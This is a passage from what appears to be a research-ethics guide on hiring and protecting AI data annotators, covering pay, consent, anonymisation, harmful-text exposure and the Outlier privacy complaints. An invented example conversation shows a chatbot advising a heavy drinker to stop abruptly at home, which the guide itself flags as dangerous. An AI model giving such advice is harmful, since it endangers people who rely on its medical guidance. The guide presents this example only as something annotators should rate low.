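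Both accounts could be accurate if the company counts the time it expects a task to take and workers count the time they spend. Outsiders would need payroll and timing records to settle the matter, and neither article had them. The two articles are also not independent evidence, since both rely on officers of the same association. Asia's testimony also appears in the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers in several countries investigate their own workplaces. Separately, Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former outsourcing workers are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions.

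Before signing, a research team should ask the vendor where the annotators live, whether they are employees or contractors, and what they receive per hour. It should also ask whether other firms supply the staff. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that one vendor, GlobalLogic, used at least seven subcontractors, some of which gave their workers no paid leave. A promise from the vendor means little if it does not bind those firms. The contract can then require the following:

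- a minimum effective hourly rate for each annotator, calculated over all working time, including training, tests and any waiting the vendor requires
- full pay for work that runs past the estimated time, unless the vendor can show that the annotator was not working
- a written reason for every rejection or suspension, an appeal to someone who did not make the decision, and prompt payment of money already earned
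- the same terms for every subcontractor
- anonymised records of hours and pay, which the research team can check against its own pilot
- a way for annotators to contact the research team without breaking a confidentiality agreement

Large clients can insist on such terms. After a union campaign, pay for raters who worked on Google's search engine through a vendor rose from as little as $10 an hour to $14 in 2023. A university team buying $12,000 of ratings has much less influence, and a vendor may refuse to share its payroll records for such a small order. In that case the team can hire the 40 annotators directly, for $7,600 plus fees, and know what each of them earned.

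## Consent and the annotators' own data

Before annotators accept a job, researchers should tell them what it pays, what the work is for, what the team will learn about them and what the public will be able to read afterwards. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), a guide for AI researchers, advises teams to obtain consent, explain how they will use the data, and follow ethics-board practice even where no board has authority. A written notice is therefore worthwhile even when annotators do not count as research subjects.

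### What to tell annotators before they start

The example team could write the following, using the corrected rate of $12 an hour.

| Item | What the notice could tell annotators |
|---|---|
| Purpose | We are a university team measuring how well a chatbot serves its users. We will also compare ratings by age and country. |
| Time | A rating takes about six minutes, so 150 ratings take about 15 hours. |
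| Pay | $1.20 a rating, and $4 for the test whether or not you pass. |
| Content | Real conversations. About 3 in 100 mention suicide or abuse. You can skip any of them without losing money. |
| What we record | Your ratings, the time each one takes, your age, your country and your platform code. We do not record your screen or IP address. |
| What we publish | Each rating under a random code, with a broad age band and region. |
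| Model training | We will not train a model on your ratings. Once we publish them, companies may. |
| Withdrawal | Stop whenever you like and keep what you have earned. To have your ratings deleted, send us your study code by 30 April. |

Prolific's *Participants' personal data* adds items that data-protection law requires: who is running the study, who else will receive the data, how long the team will keep it, and how participants can exercise their privacy rights. Prolific generally regards the researcher as the data controller, the party legally responsible for these matters.

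The purpose given to annotators should be specific enough for them to object to it. *PRISM* told its annotators that their labels would calibrate a scoring rubric and a model that acted as a judge. "Improving AI" would also have been true, but it could describe work on a weapon or an advertising system.

The consent item on model training is the easiest to get wrong, because a team with no commercial plans may still release its data under a licence that allows commercial use. *They Are Not the Same* (2026), a study of how models explain emotions, releases its labels under such a licence, CC BY 4.0. Its annotators were among its authors and knew about the release, but crowdworkers would not know unless it was stated in the consent notice. US rules do not solve this problem, since the Common Rule's consent item on commercial profit covers biological samples, not labels.

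*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, describes "reluctant" contributors who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had the information and the chance. One interviewee felt informed when she consented but later could not withdraw in some contexts. People may rate differently if they know a model could learn from them, but that is a reason to give everyone the same short notice at the start, not to leave out this information.

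Participants' right to withdraw should have a stated deadline. One University of Edinburgh consent form gives the last day for withdrawing and warns that the researchers may be unable to delete anonymised data from public repositories afterwards, though they will still delete personal data from their own records. TU Braunschweig's *Information on data protection* lets participants ask for deletion by quoting their Prolific code or a participant number, but excludes anonymous data in analyses already run or published. The survey by Velutharambath and colleagues stored no identifying details, so participants could withdraw only by closing the browser before they finished. All three arrangements are reasonable if participants know about them in advance.

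The example team should also budget for withdrawals. If one annotator asks it to delete 150 ratings, replacing them costs $180.

### Why a contract or a platform's terms are not consent

A contract with an annotator exchanges ratings for money, while consent is permission to study a person, who can withdraw it without penalty. An annotator who contracts to do 150 ratings and stops at 60 may have broken an agreement, but a research subject is entitled to stop at that point. The Common Rule also bars consent forms from making subjects waive legal rights, whereas contracts for services often contain such waivers.

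Accepting a platform's terms of service does not amount to consent to a particular study. Annotators accept the terms when they open an account, perhaps years before the study exists, so the terms cannot describe its purpose, its content or what the team will publish. Annotators who refuse the terms cannot take any job on the site. Prolific does not treat its own terms as enough. It requires researchers to provide a privacy notice, and in an archived help page it tells them to seek consent in every study.

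Some researchers rely on a crowdsourcing platform's general terms instead of a separate consent form. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) asked 301 writers for their country of birth, age band and gender, among many other details, and cites the terms of the platform Toloka in place of such a form. The survey may not have broken any American rule, since exempt surveys do not need a consent form, but general terms could not tell the writers what this team would do with their answers.

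*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) did better. The researchers hired computer scientists through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The job offer described the task and the data they would collect, and included a participation agreement that people implicitly accepted by taking the job. But a single click covered everything, so nobody could take the work and refuse one use of the data. The organisation also used the same agreement for all its Upwork annotation projects. A separate box for each optional use, such as publishing comments, would let people refuse that use with almost no extra work for the researchers.

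European law also requires a legal basis for holding the data. Consent is one possible basis, but a university may rely on another, such as its public task of doing research, and still ask for consent on ethical grounds. If the university intends to keep some data after a person withdraws, its notice to annotators should not suggest that it can hold the data only with that person's consent.

### How annotators become identifiable

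Annotators rarely give researchers their names, and Prolific forbids researchers from collecting directly identifying details without its approval (*Can I ask participants for their personal information/identifiers?*). The most common way to identify an annotator is through their platform ID. Prolific tells participants in *How we protect your data and privacy* that this ID means their details are "anonymized". In its guidance for researchers, it correctly calls the same data pseudonymised, because a code has replaced the name but the data still count as personal. If a researcher copies the word "anonymous" into a notice, the notice is not yet accurate.

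Free-text answers can identify annotators even without an ID code. An annotator might explain a low rating by writing that she runs the only hospice in her town and the chatbot's advice was wrong. Voice recordings are harder to disguise, because a colleague may recognise the speaker even if nothing they say identifies them. A team that needs only the words can transcribe the recordings and then delete them.

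Ordinary demographic details are the least obvious risk. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that anonymise text, points out that an exact birth date narrows down who someone could be far more than gender does, and that a rare value (living in Rhode Island) does so more than a common one (living in California). Combining details narrows the possibilities further. The table shows this for a 52-year-old woman living in Kenya in the example study. The second column uses her country and the six age bands of the writers' questionnaire, and the third uses broader groups.

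| Details published | Annotators who match, exact country and six age bands | Annotators who match, two regions and two age bands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Where she lives | 6 (Kenya) | 16 (India or Kenya) |
| Also her gender | 3 | 8 |
| Also her age band | 1 (46–55) | 5 (46 or over) |

Country, gender and age band can together single out an annotator in a small group. With four countries, two genders and six age bands, there are 48 possible combinations for 40 people. If every combination were equally likely, about 18 of the 40 would have a combination no one else shares. Real groups are uneven, so usually fewer people have a unique combination, but those who do tend to be the ones who differ most from the rest.

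A stranger could not name her from this table, because tens of thousands of Kenyan women are 52. But someone who knows that she took part, such as her sister or another annotator she met in a workers' forum, could identify her and read all 150 of her ratings. Dryad's *Best Practices*, the guidance of a public data repository, therefore requires that nothing in a dataset identify a person, whether alone or "in aggregate".

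### New codes, coarser categories and deletion dates

The example team should give each annotator a new random code. Scrambling the Prolific ID with a standard formula is not enough, because other researchers hold lists of IDs and could run the same formula on them to find a match. The team should also use fresh codes in its next study, so that readers can't link an annotator's ratings across the two studies.

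Coarser categories help, as the right-hand column shows, but some groups are still too small. *WELD* (2025), a dataset on emotions at work, describes a minimum group size of five as a common threshold. The 52-year-old's group now meets it. However, of the eight women in India or Kenya, five are 46 or over, so the other three form a group that is too small. Two regions, two genders and two age bands make eight combinations, so 40 people can fill each with five only if they divide evenly. The threshold must also count people rather than rows, because one annotator's 150 ratings take up 150 rows.

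The team cannot delete the platform codes immediately because Prolific requires researchers to record them, partly so that they can act on invalid work. The file linking these codes to the study codes should be stored separately from the ratings, and only one or two people should be able to open it. If the last rating arrives on 1 March, the team could settle pay and appeals during that month and delete the linking file on the 31st. Annotators could still withdraw until 30 April by quoting the study code they received on finishing. Because such a link can affect the survey exemption, the ethics application should mention the file and its deletion date.

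Prolific also tells researchers not to collect IP addresses, cookies or device information unless they need them. Some survey software records IP addresses by default, so the team should check its settings before the pilot.

### Whether to publish labels by annotator

Researchers who want to study disagreement between annotators need to know which ratings came from the same person, and often something about that person. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A dataset with only majority labels would have hidden this. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critique of annotation practice, even calls "ground truth" an illusion. Reviewers also increasingly ask about annotators, and the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues checks whether papers report annotators' nationality and education.

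Data protection, however, is a reason to collect and publish as little as possible. *They Are Not the Same* released labels and item identifiers with no demographic fields, and *PRISM* reported agreement only in aggregate. Neither study was about who the annotators were, so little was lost in either case.

Describing annotators as a group is often a workable compromise. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports that four of its nine student volunteers were gender minorities and at least three identified as neurodivergent, without linking these details to individuals. Readers learn whose judgments shaped the data. But in a group of nine, classmates might still guess which details apply to whom, so even a group description needs the volunteers' agreement.

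A reasonable rule is to publish the least detailed version that can answer the questions the release is meant for. Three unlinked ratings per conversation are enough to measure how often people disagree. Random codes become necessary if readers will ask whether some annotators are consistently harsher than others. Demographic details should accompany the codes only if all of these conditions hold:

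1. The team wrote down, before recruiting, an analysis that needs each detail.
2. The annotators knew about the publication and agreed to it.
3. Every combination of details covers at least five annotators.
4. A person's ratings would not expose something damaging, such as a religious or political view, if someone recognised them.

If any condition fails, the team can publish results by group and keep the individual records under controlled access, sharing them only with approved researchers who accept limits on their use.

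The team in the example study did not plan to analyse gender, so it should not keep that data, even if the platform supplies it. Without gender, the 16 annotators in India and Kenya form two age groups of eight, and the other 24 can be grouped just as safely. The team still has to check the fourth condition, since some conversations may concern religion, and it can leave the codes off the ratings of those conversations.

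Merging Kenya with India under this rule hides any difference between them, and researchers have often ignored disagreement from small groups. The best remedy is to recruit enough annotators from each country at the start. If the team had ten from each country, instead of only six from Kenya, it could publish each person's exact country, provided it left out age.

### The complaints against Outlier

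Researchers who hire through a vendor may have little control over what it collects. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints under the General Data Protection Regulation against Scale AI over Outlier, the company's platform for AI training work. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that each complaint represents one worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators, because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU that would give a single regulator the lead.

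The first grievance is the tracking of people while they work. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes up to 19 trackers, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group that supported the complaints, found that the records could be turned into a video replay of a session. The Dutch complaint lists connections to LinkedIn, Google and others on 22 May 2026.

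The second grievance is that identity checks are invasive and repeated without explanation. Workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company. The third is that four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and received no answer. The regulation normally allows one month to reply, or three for complex requests, so if the allegation is true, even the latest request was overdue by October.

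Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate", according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), which draws on a Reuters story of 28 October. The company said that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, and that its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and ensure accurate payment. It added that some projects use a separate screen-recording tool, which contributors switch on themselves.

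These are legitimate aims, and a client who pays for human judgments has good reason to want proof that a real, qualified person gave them. But the appeal to consent is weaker than it sounds. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Outlier's notice on screen monitoring relies on "legitimate interests" under the regulation rather than consent. This legal basis requires the company to weigh its needs against workers' rights. Workers may refuse monitoring, but they then cannot start or continue paid sessions on projects that require it. The notice covers only screen monitoring, so it does not settle whether the advertising trackers or the face checks are lawful.

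None of the four regulators had ruled by early November 2026, and noyb gave no date for a decision. The practice also occurs outside Scale AI. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace-monitoring platforms and found that all nine passed identifying details about workers to other companies, including Facebook and Google.

Monitoring can also expose people who never joined the platform. Outlier captures images of the screen about once a minute, according to its notice, and these may include information about third parties. If the example team hired through a platform that monitored all 600 hours of rating this way, the platform would capture about 36,000 images, most of them showing a chatbot user's private conversation. The team should read the platform's monitoring notice before uploading any conversations and ask for a project without screen capture.

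## Working with disturbing or harmful text

The example team told its annotators that about 3 in 100 conversations mention suicide or abuse. The team did not seek out this material, which appears in any large set of real chats. Other studies collect harmful text on purpose, and their annotators may read little else.

### Who meets harmful text

Annotators who label toxicity judge how hateful or abusive a text is, so much of what they read is unpleasant by design. Safety raters check whether a model's replies break rules, for example by encouraging self-harm. Hostile testing is more demanding because testers have to invent the prompts that draw out harmful replies. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of such work at Microsoft, describes tests of how models respond to bereaved users and to users who say they intend to harm themselves.

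Automation doesn't necessarily spare people from harmful text. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) points out that people who review the output of automated tests face exposure similar to that of people who write the attacks by hand. *Locating Risk* (2025) notes that as software takes over routine labelling, the work left for people is increasingly sensitive.

*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) is the usual starting point for norms in NLP. It distinguishes harmful text that a study seeks from harmful text that it comes across. Annotators on a hate-speech study see more harmful text but know to expect it, whereas someone who signed up to rate text about train times does not expect to read an account of a rape.

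Kirk and colleagues also separate three groups at risk. Annotators and researchers may suffer from reading harmful text repeatedly. Readers and reviewers of a paper may find its examples distressing. The people whom the text describes or attacks can be harmed even if they never read the paper, because reprinting a stereotype without comment helps to spread it. Protecting one group may not protect another. A warning at the top of a paper comes too late for an annotator who has read 5,000 abusive posts, and it doesn't help the people those posts insult.

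### What exposure does to people

Most of the evidence concerns content moderators, who decide which posts a platform should remove. Even for them, *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies of wellbeing and little agreement on what to measure.

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators in several countries and followed a smaller American sample over time, with data labellers and technical-support workers for comparison. In both samples, at least 25.9% of moderators scored above the cut-off that suggests post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

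Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, received answers from 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company, so their results are less likely to reflect only the unhappiest staff. On a distress scale from 0 to 40, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 17.2% of students in an older study. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who scored almost the same as those who saw it less often. Daily exposure may therefore matter more than occasional exposure. The survey can't show which way the effect runs, because it asked how often people saw content that they found distressing, and someone who is already struggling may find more of it distressing.

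People who test models may face a different strain because they write some of the abuse themselves. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue this largely by analogy. Actors who play sick patients for medical trainees have developed some of the symptoms they perform. In a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed signs of stress while giving electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. Testers in interviews and press reports describe guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. But Pendse and colleagues collected no new data, and they acknowledge that testers in an early Anthropic study felt positive about the work. They also state that 93.1% of moderators in a survey by Spence and others had moderate to severe distress, but Spence and DeMarco give the figure as 34.6%.

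In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, who are commonly stereotyped as inferior, to spend 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot repeat that stereotype. Participants' distress rose sharply (Cohen's *d* of 1.08, meaning that the average rise was slightly larger than the spread of individual changes). They also became less confident that others valued their group, although their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because of their reactions. Yet 14 thought the session was too short, and many took pride in protecting people like themselves. The study had no comparison group doing a neutral task, and the researchers measured distress only immediately before and after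 the session.

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to an ordinary rating job. Eighty people each judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful. The 20 who saw the comments unaltered took about 18 minutes, and their mood score, on a scale from −24 to 24, fell from 12.0 to 1.95. Boredom may have caused some of the fall, but the study can't separate its effect because no group judged 100 harmless comments. Everyone also began by watching a one-minute meditation video, which may have raised their starting score.

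Surveys of annotators give mixed results on how harmful text affects their wellbeing. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) asked people who labelled toxic text to compare the job with similar tasks without such language. Going by each person's most negative answer, 30.2% said it harmed their wellbeing much more and 32.1% a bit more. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) asked a similar question. A worse effect was reported in 12 of 533 surveys after adversarial testing (2.3%) and 13 of 209 after rating (6.2%). Part of the gap comes from the later project counting every survey rather than each person's worst answer. Many of its annotators may also have seen little harmful text, since most people in its pilots said they had seen none.

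### What does not carry over to a short task

The PTSD rate among moderators is almost useless for estimating the risk to someone who rates a few abusive conversations in 15 hours of mostly harmless chat. Moderators may make a decision every 10 to 30 seconds, thousands of times in a shift, for months or years. Many also see images and video. In Spence and DeMarco's sample, 34.4% reported exposure to child sexual abuse material.

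But annotators on short tasks lack some of the protection that moderators have. Some employers screen moderators psychologically before hiring them and provide counselling, and most moderators have colleagues who understand the work. A crowdworker at home may have none of this, and may have spent the morning sorting threats for another client. The short studies support only the narrower conclusion that less than an hour of abusive text can lower people's mood considerably, and nobody has shown how long the effect lasts.

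### Protective measures in order

Before recruiting anyone, a team should decide whether people need to see the text at all. Kirk and colleagues suggest using dummy data while writing code, and methods that need fewer labelled examples. A model can do a first sort, though the team then has to check how well it sorts. Softening the text is less promising, although studies of images found that blurring or removing colour improved moderators' mood without hurting their accuracy. When Park and colleagues hid the group under attack or replaced offensive phrases with milder ones, participants' mood fell just as much as it did with the original text. Participants also rated the hateful comments as less severe, at about 3.6 on a five-point scale instead of 3.94, so softening the text would distort data on severity.

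Anyone who reads harmful text should have chosen to. Kim and colleagues mentioned offensive content in their recruitment notice, then used a questionnaire on trauma symptoms to exclude seven applicants, whom they told about counselling. This screening seems proportionate when people will be provoking insults about themselves. For a short rating job, it would mean collecting health data from strangers, so a simple choice between two kinds of work is better. None of the studies above compares volunteers with people assigned to harmful text, so the case for opting in rests more on respect than on measured benefit.

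Letting annotators opt in to harmful material can bias the ratings. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which men and conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did. If volunteers are the people least disturbed by such material, they may rate its severity too low. A team can check for this by comparing volunteers' ratings with other annotators' ratings of the same harmless conversations, though similar ratings there would not rule out a difference on harmful ones.

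Warnings should be specific enough to help annotators decide whether to read the text. "About 5 in 100 conversations describe suicide, abuse or sexual violence, sometimes in detail" is more useful than "may contain sensitive content". But warnings do not make the text less distressing to read. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2022) combined the results of 12 reports and found that warnings had no effect on how people felt about the negative material, but reliably made them feel worse while waiting for it. Warnings did not lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances made them more likely to look at it.

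Defenders of warnings reply that the purpose is to give people a choice, not to comfort them. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023) reports this argument, and Kirk and colleagues, who knew of earlier research by Bridgland, judged that the benefits of clear signposting probably outweigh the risks. The argument suits annotation well, because people cannot consent to a task without knowing what is in it, even if the knowledge makes them nervous. The finding on avoidance still weakens it. If few people act on a warning, it gives them little choice in practice, and an annotator who loses a day's pay by declining has hardly any. The team should therefore offer those who decline the same amount of other work at the same rate. An ethics application should list a warning under consent, not as a measure that reduces distress.

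Teams have set very different daily limits. *STEMTOX* (2025), a study of toxic memes, gave annotators 50 items a day and held 15-minute wellbeing sessions. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) repeats an older rule of at most three hours a day, with breaks and meetings, and describes such precautions as enough to safeguard mental health. That claim is far too confident, because the evidence for any particular limit is indirect. Spence and DeMarco's results give some support to avoiding daily exposure, but Gauthier and colleagues found that hours of distressing content did not robustly predict moderators' symptoms, while workplace culture and ways of coping did. A crowdworker in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) had to walk away from the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech. For untrained annotators, a limit of less than an hour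 a day is easier to defend than a limit of three hours.

Mixing harmful items with ordinary ones is common advice. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends spreading difficult work across a team, and Pendse and colleagues borrow a similar idea from social work, where varied caseloads help prevent exhaustion. Mixing does not remove the effect of harmful text, since half the comments in Park and colleagues' study were harmless and annotators' mood still fell. Spreading the work is also harder when annotators opt in, because the fewer people volunteer, the more each of them has to read.

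Annotators should be able to skip an item and still be paid. Kim and colleagues promised full pay to anyone who stopped, and one participant ended the task ten minutes early. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, let annotators take breaks, mark items as unsure and contact the team about upsetting ones. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* acknowledges that people may already have read the text before they skip it. To address this, the team can hide each flagged conversation behind a short label, such as "describes self-harm", and let the annotator open it or move on. Park and colleagues tested a version in which people clicked to see the original wording. Some valued the moment to prepare, but their mood was no better afterwards, so the main benefit of such a label is that annotators can refuse to read the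 text.

The evidence for professional support is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but no less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality did worse on every measure. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) studied a resilience course at TaskUs, a company that employs moderators. Among the 131 people they surveyed three times over about a year, secondary traumatic stress stayed nearly flat, at 20.2 and then 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50. The researchers work for TaskUs and had no control group, and people who were coping badly may have left before the third survey. A small team can at least give annotators free helpline numbers for their own countries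 and a contact who has no say over pay.

Check-ins take little effort. The toxicity annotators in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* answered a wellbeing question after their first 100 labels and then roughly every 2 hours 45 minutes, in a survey that included a reminder of the help available. Kirk and colleagues recommend both anonymous and individual channels, since some people will not admit distress to the person who hired them. Check-ins may not reduce distress, but they let the team know when to stop. For testers who play hostile users, Pendse and colleagues suggest a separate computer profile for the work and methods that actors use to leave a role behind, such as talking about it with others afterwards. They present these as ideas to adapt and report no trials with testers.

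### If 5% of the example conversations are explicit

Suppose 5% of the example conversations contain explicit accounts of suicide, abuse or sexual violence. That makes 100 conversations and 300 ratings. If the team assigns them at random, each of the 40 annotators will rate 7 or 8 on average, which takes about 45 minutes at six minutes a rating. One or two people would probably get 13 or more by chance.

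| Arrangement | Explicit ratings per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 annotators share the 100 conversations | 7.5 | 45 minutes |
| 20 volunteers share them | 15 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 10 volunteers share them | 30 | 3 hours |
| 20 volunteers share a random 40 of the 100 | 6 | 36 minutes |

The sample of 40 is a good choice if the team only wants an overall score for the chatbot. Each sampled conversation counts 2.5 times in the total, to represent those nobody rated. If the chatbot serves users well in about 70% of conversations, the margin of error on the overall score grows only from 2.0 to 2.1 percentage points. But for the explicit conversations alone, it grows from about 9 points to 14. A team that mainly wants to know how the chatbot treats people in crisis should rate all 100 and recruit more volunteers, so that each still reads only a few.

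The team also has to find these conversations without asking 40 people to read everything. A keyword search or a model run on the team's own computers can flag likely ones. If the filter misses 10 of the 100, those 10 stay in the ordinary batches and produce 30 ratings, and about half of the annotators would still see at least one. Every conversation therefore needs a skip button, flagged or not. The team also has to change the consent notice from 3 in 100 to 5 in 100 and explain in it that the filter is imperfect.

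Volunteers could open two explicit conversations a day for three days, mixed in with ordinary ones. If they skipped a quarter of the 120 ratings, paying for both the skipped ratings and their replacements would add $36 to the cost.

### Printing and sharing harmful examples

Kirk and colleagues give four rules for presenting harmful text in papers: preview, distance, disclaim and respect. Authors should warn readers at least a page before the first example, usually in the abstract or introduction. *HateBuffer* is one of many papers that now carry a warning on the first page. Authors should quote as little as possible, mark each quotation so that nobody mistakes it for their own view, and correct any false claim they quote. They should also remove usernames, and "a Twitter user, November 2020" is often enough to identify the source. Kirk and colleagues turned these rules into a checklist,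 HarmCheck, which also covers how the team protected its annotators.

The main NLP conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Starting with EMNLP 2025, each accepted paper appears with the Responsible NLP checklist its authors completed, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without full review (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* tells reviewers to judge by the ACL code of ethics instead of their own country's laws, and to suggest how authors could fix each problem. A reviewer who finds an example upsetting should therefore be able to say what the authors ought to do about it.

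Masking slurs is the most disputed of these practices. Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing*, surveyed 150 ACL papers and found that authors usually masked offensive words in English but not in other languages, and did so inconsistently. They warn that masking makes content harder to evaluate, especially for non-native speakers. Readers who can't tell which word was masked can't judge whether annotators labelled it correctly. If softened comments seemed less severe to participants in Park and colleagues' study, masked examples may also lead readers to underestimate how disturbing the annotators' material was.

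These are good reasons to keep the original wording available, but it need not appear in the body of the paper. Placeholders such as "[SLUR]" preserve a sentence's grammar and are enough when the point is how a classifier fails on a type of attack. When the exact word decides the label, authors can mask it consistently in the main text and give the full word once, in an appendix behind a warning. Nozza and Hovy's software tool, PrOf, standardises masking across languages.

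Some material should not be public. The simulated attacks in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* produced usable harmful content, including a story about making ricin, a poison. The research team shares such outputs only on request, with other researchers and the affected developers' safety teams. It also promised that, before any release, it would notify the developers of the open models it tested. By contrast, *GENDIS* plans to release its lists of abusive keywords with documentation and a warning. This is reasonable because a list of insults gives an attacker little they could not find with a search engine.

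The example team has less reason than either to quote its worst conversations. It can summarise a conversation in a sentence or invent a similar one, and readers will still understand what the chatbot got wrong. A verbatim account of an assault would expose the person who typed it, even with their name removed.

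## Removing personal data from conversations

Anonymising a conversation means changing it until nobody has a reasonable way to work out who wrote it or whom it mentions. The example team needs to do this before 40 strangers read its 2,000 conversations, and more carefully if it wants to publish them. Deleting names is the easiest step, but it often achieves little by itself.

### An invented conversation

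One conversation from the example study has eight turns, four from a user and four from the chatbot. The user gives her name, Moira Tennant, and her email address, and asks for help with a letter requesting two weeks' leave from the clinic in Inverlarig, a small fishing town. The chatbot drafts the letter and repeats her name and the clinic's. She then says that her brother Callum has been drinking a bottle of vodka a day since the fish plant closed in March and recently drove his van into the harbour wall. The chatbot expresses sympathy for her and Callum and asks about symptoms.

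Moira replies that Callum shakes in the mornings. She can't ask the town's doctor, because she is the only midwife there and works with the doctor every day. The chatbot advises that Callum stop drinking at once, at home, while she watches him. She asks whether to do this before his 40th birthday on 14 June, and adds that "cal" has agreed. The chatbot answers that the week before the birthday would be ideal for "cal".

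It is dangerous for a chatbot to advise a heavy drinker who shakes in the mornings to stop suddenly, because he can have seizures and needs medical supervision. An annotator who reads the whole exchange should give the chatbot a very low score, and the team wants to keep the details that justify that score.

### Why a table is easier

Names are harder to remove from a conversation than from a table, where a program can delete the name column. In Moira's conversation, names and addresses occur eight times across seven turns, and her brother's name is spelled two ways. Four of the eight mentions are in the chatbot's replies, so cleaning only Moira's messages would leave half of them.

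Stories are harder to anonymise than names because details that are common separately can identify someone in combination. Many people are midwives, for example, but Inverlarig has only one. When the team published details of its annotators, it could count how many of them shared each combination of region and age. If an annotator mentions that their brother drove into a harbour wall, anyone in the town could name him immediately, but the team has no list it could use to count how many people the story fits.

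The most sensitive information is about Moira's brother Callum, who never used the chatbot or agreed to anything. If the team removed every trace of Moira, it would still hold a record of his drinking. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, raised a similar problem in a letter about search records that Google's parent company must share with rival search engines. The legal duty to anonymise those records covers only the person who typed the search, but ordinary data-protection rules still apply in full to anyone else who appears in them.

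Many chats contain no such personal details. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) analysed 172,509 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and found that the median conversation contained only 45 words from the user. Carefully anonymising the long, personal conversations therefore takes less work than the size of a dataset suggests.

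### The European test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the regulation's preamble, people are identifiable if the organisation holding the data, or somebody else, is reasonably likely to use some means of identifying them. That likelihood depends partly on the cost, the time required and the available technology.

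The most detailed guidance on this test is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ. The draft requires the chance of identification to be insignificant in practice, but not zero. The EDPB lists people who might identify someone, including neighbours, colleagues, investigative journalists, dishonest employees and criminals. It cautions against arguing that nobody would be motivated to try, because motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident.

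The Board proposes three criteria: whether anyone can isolate one person's record, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. If none of these is possible, the data are safely anonymous. Free text will usually fail the first criterion, because conversations are almost always unique unless they are very short. Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, but the team then has to show that the isolated record does not lead to a person.

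The Board also treats an entire dataset as containing personal data if even one person in it is identifiable, unless the team separates the anonymous records and handles them on their own. Without that separation, the GDPR would apply to all 2,000 conversations even if Moira's were the only one that wasn't anonymous.

### Coded data and EDPS v SRB

Suppose the chatbot company replaces each account name with a code, keeps the list that connects codes to names, and gives the team the coded conversations. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation, because nobody can attribute the data to a particular person without extra information, which the company stores separately and protects. The company still holds personal data, and a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court bears on whether the team does too.

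The case, described in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), followed the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, and the dispute went to court.

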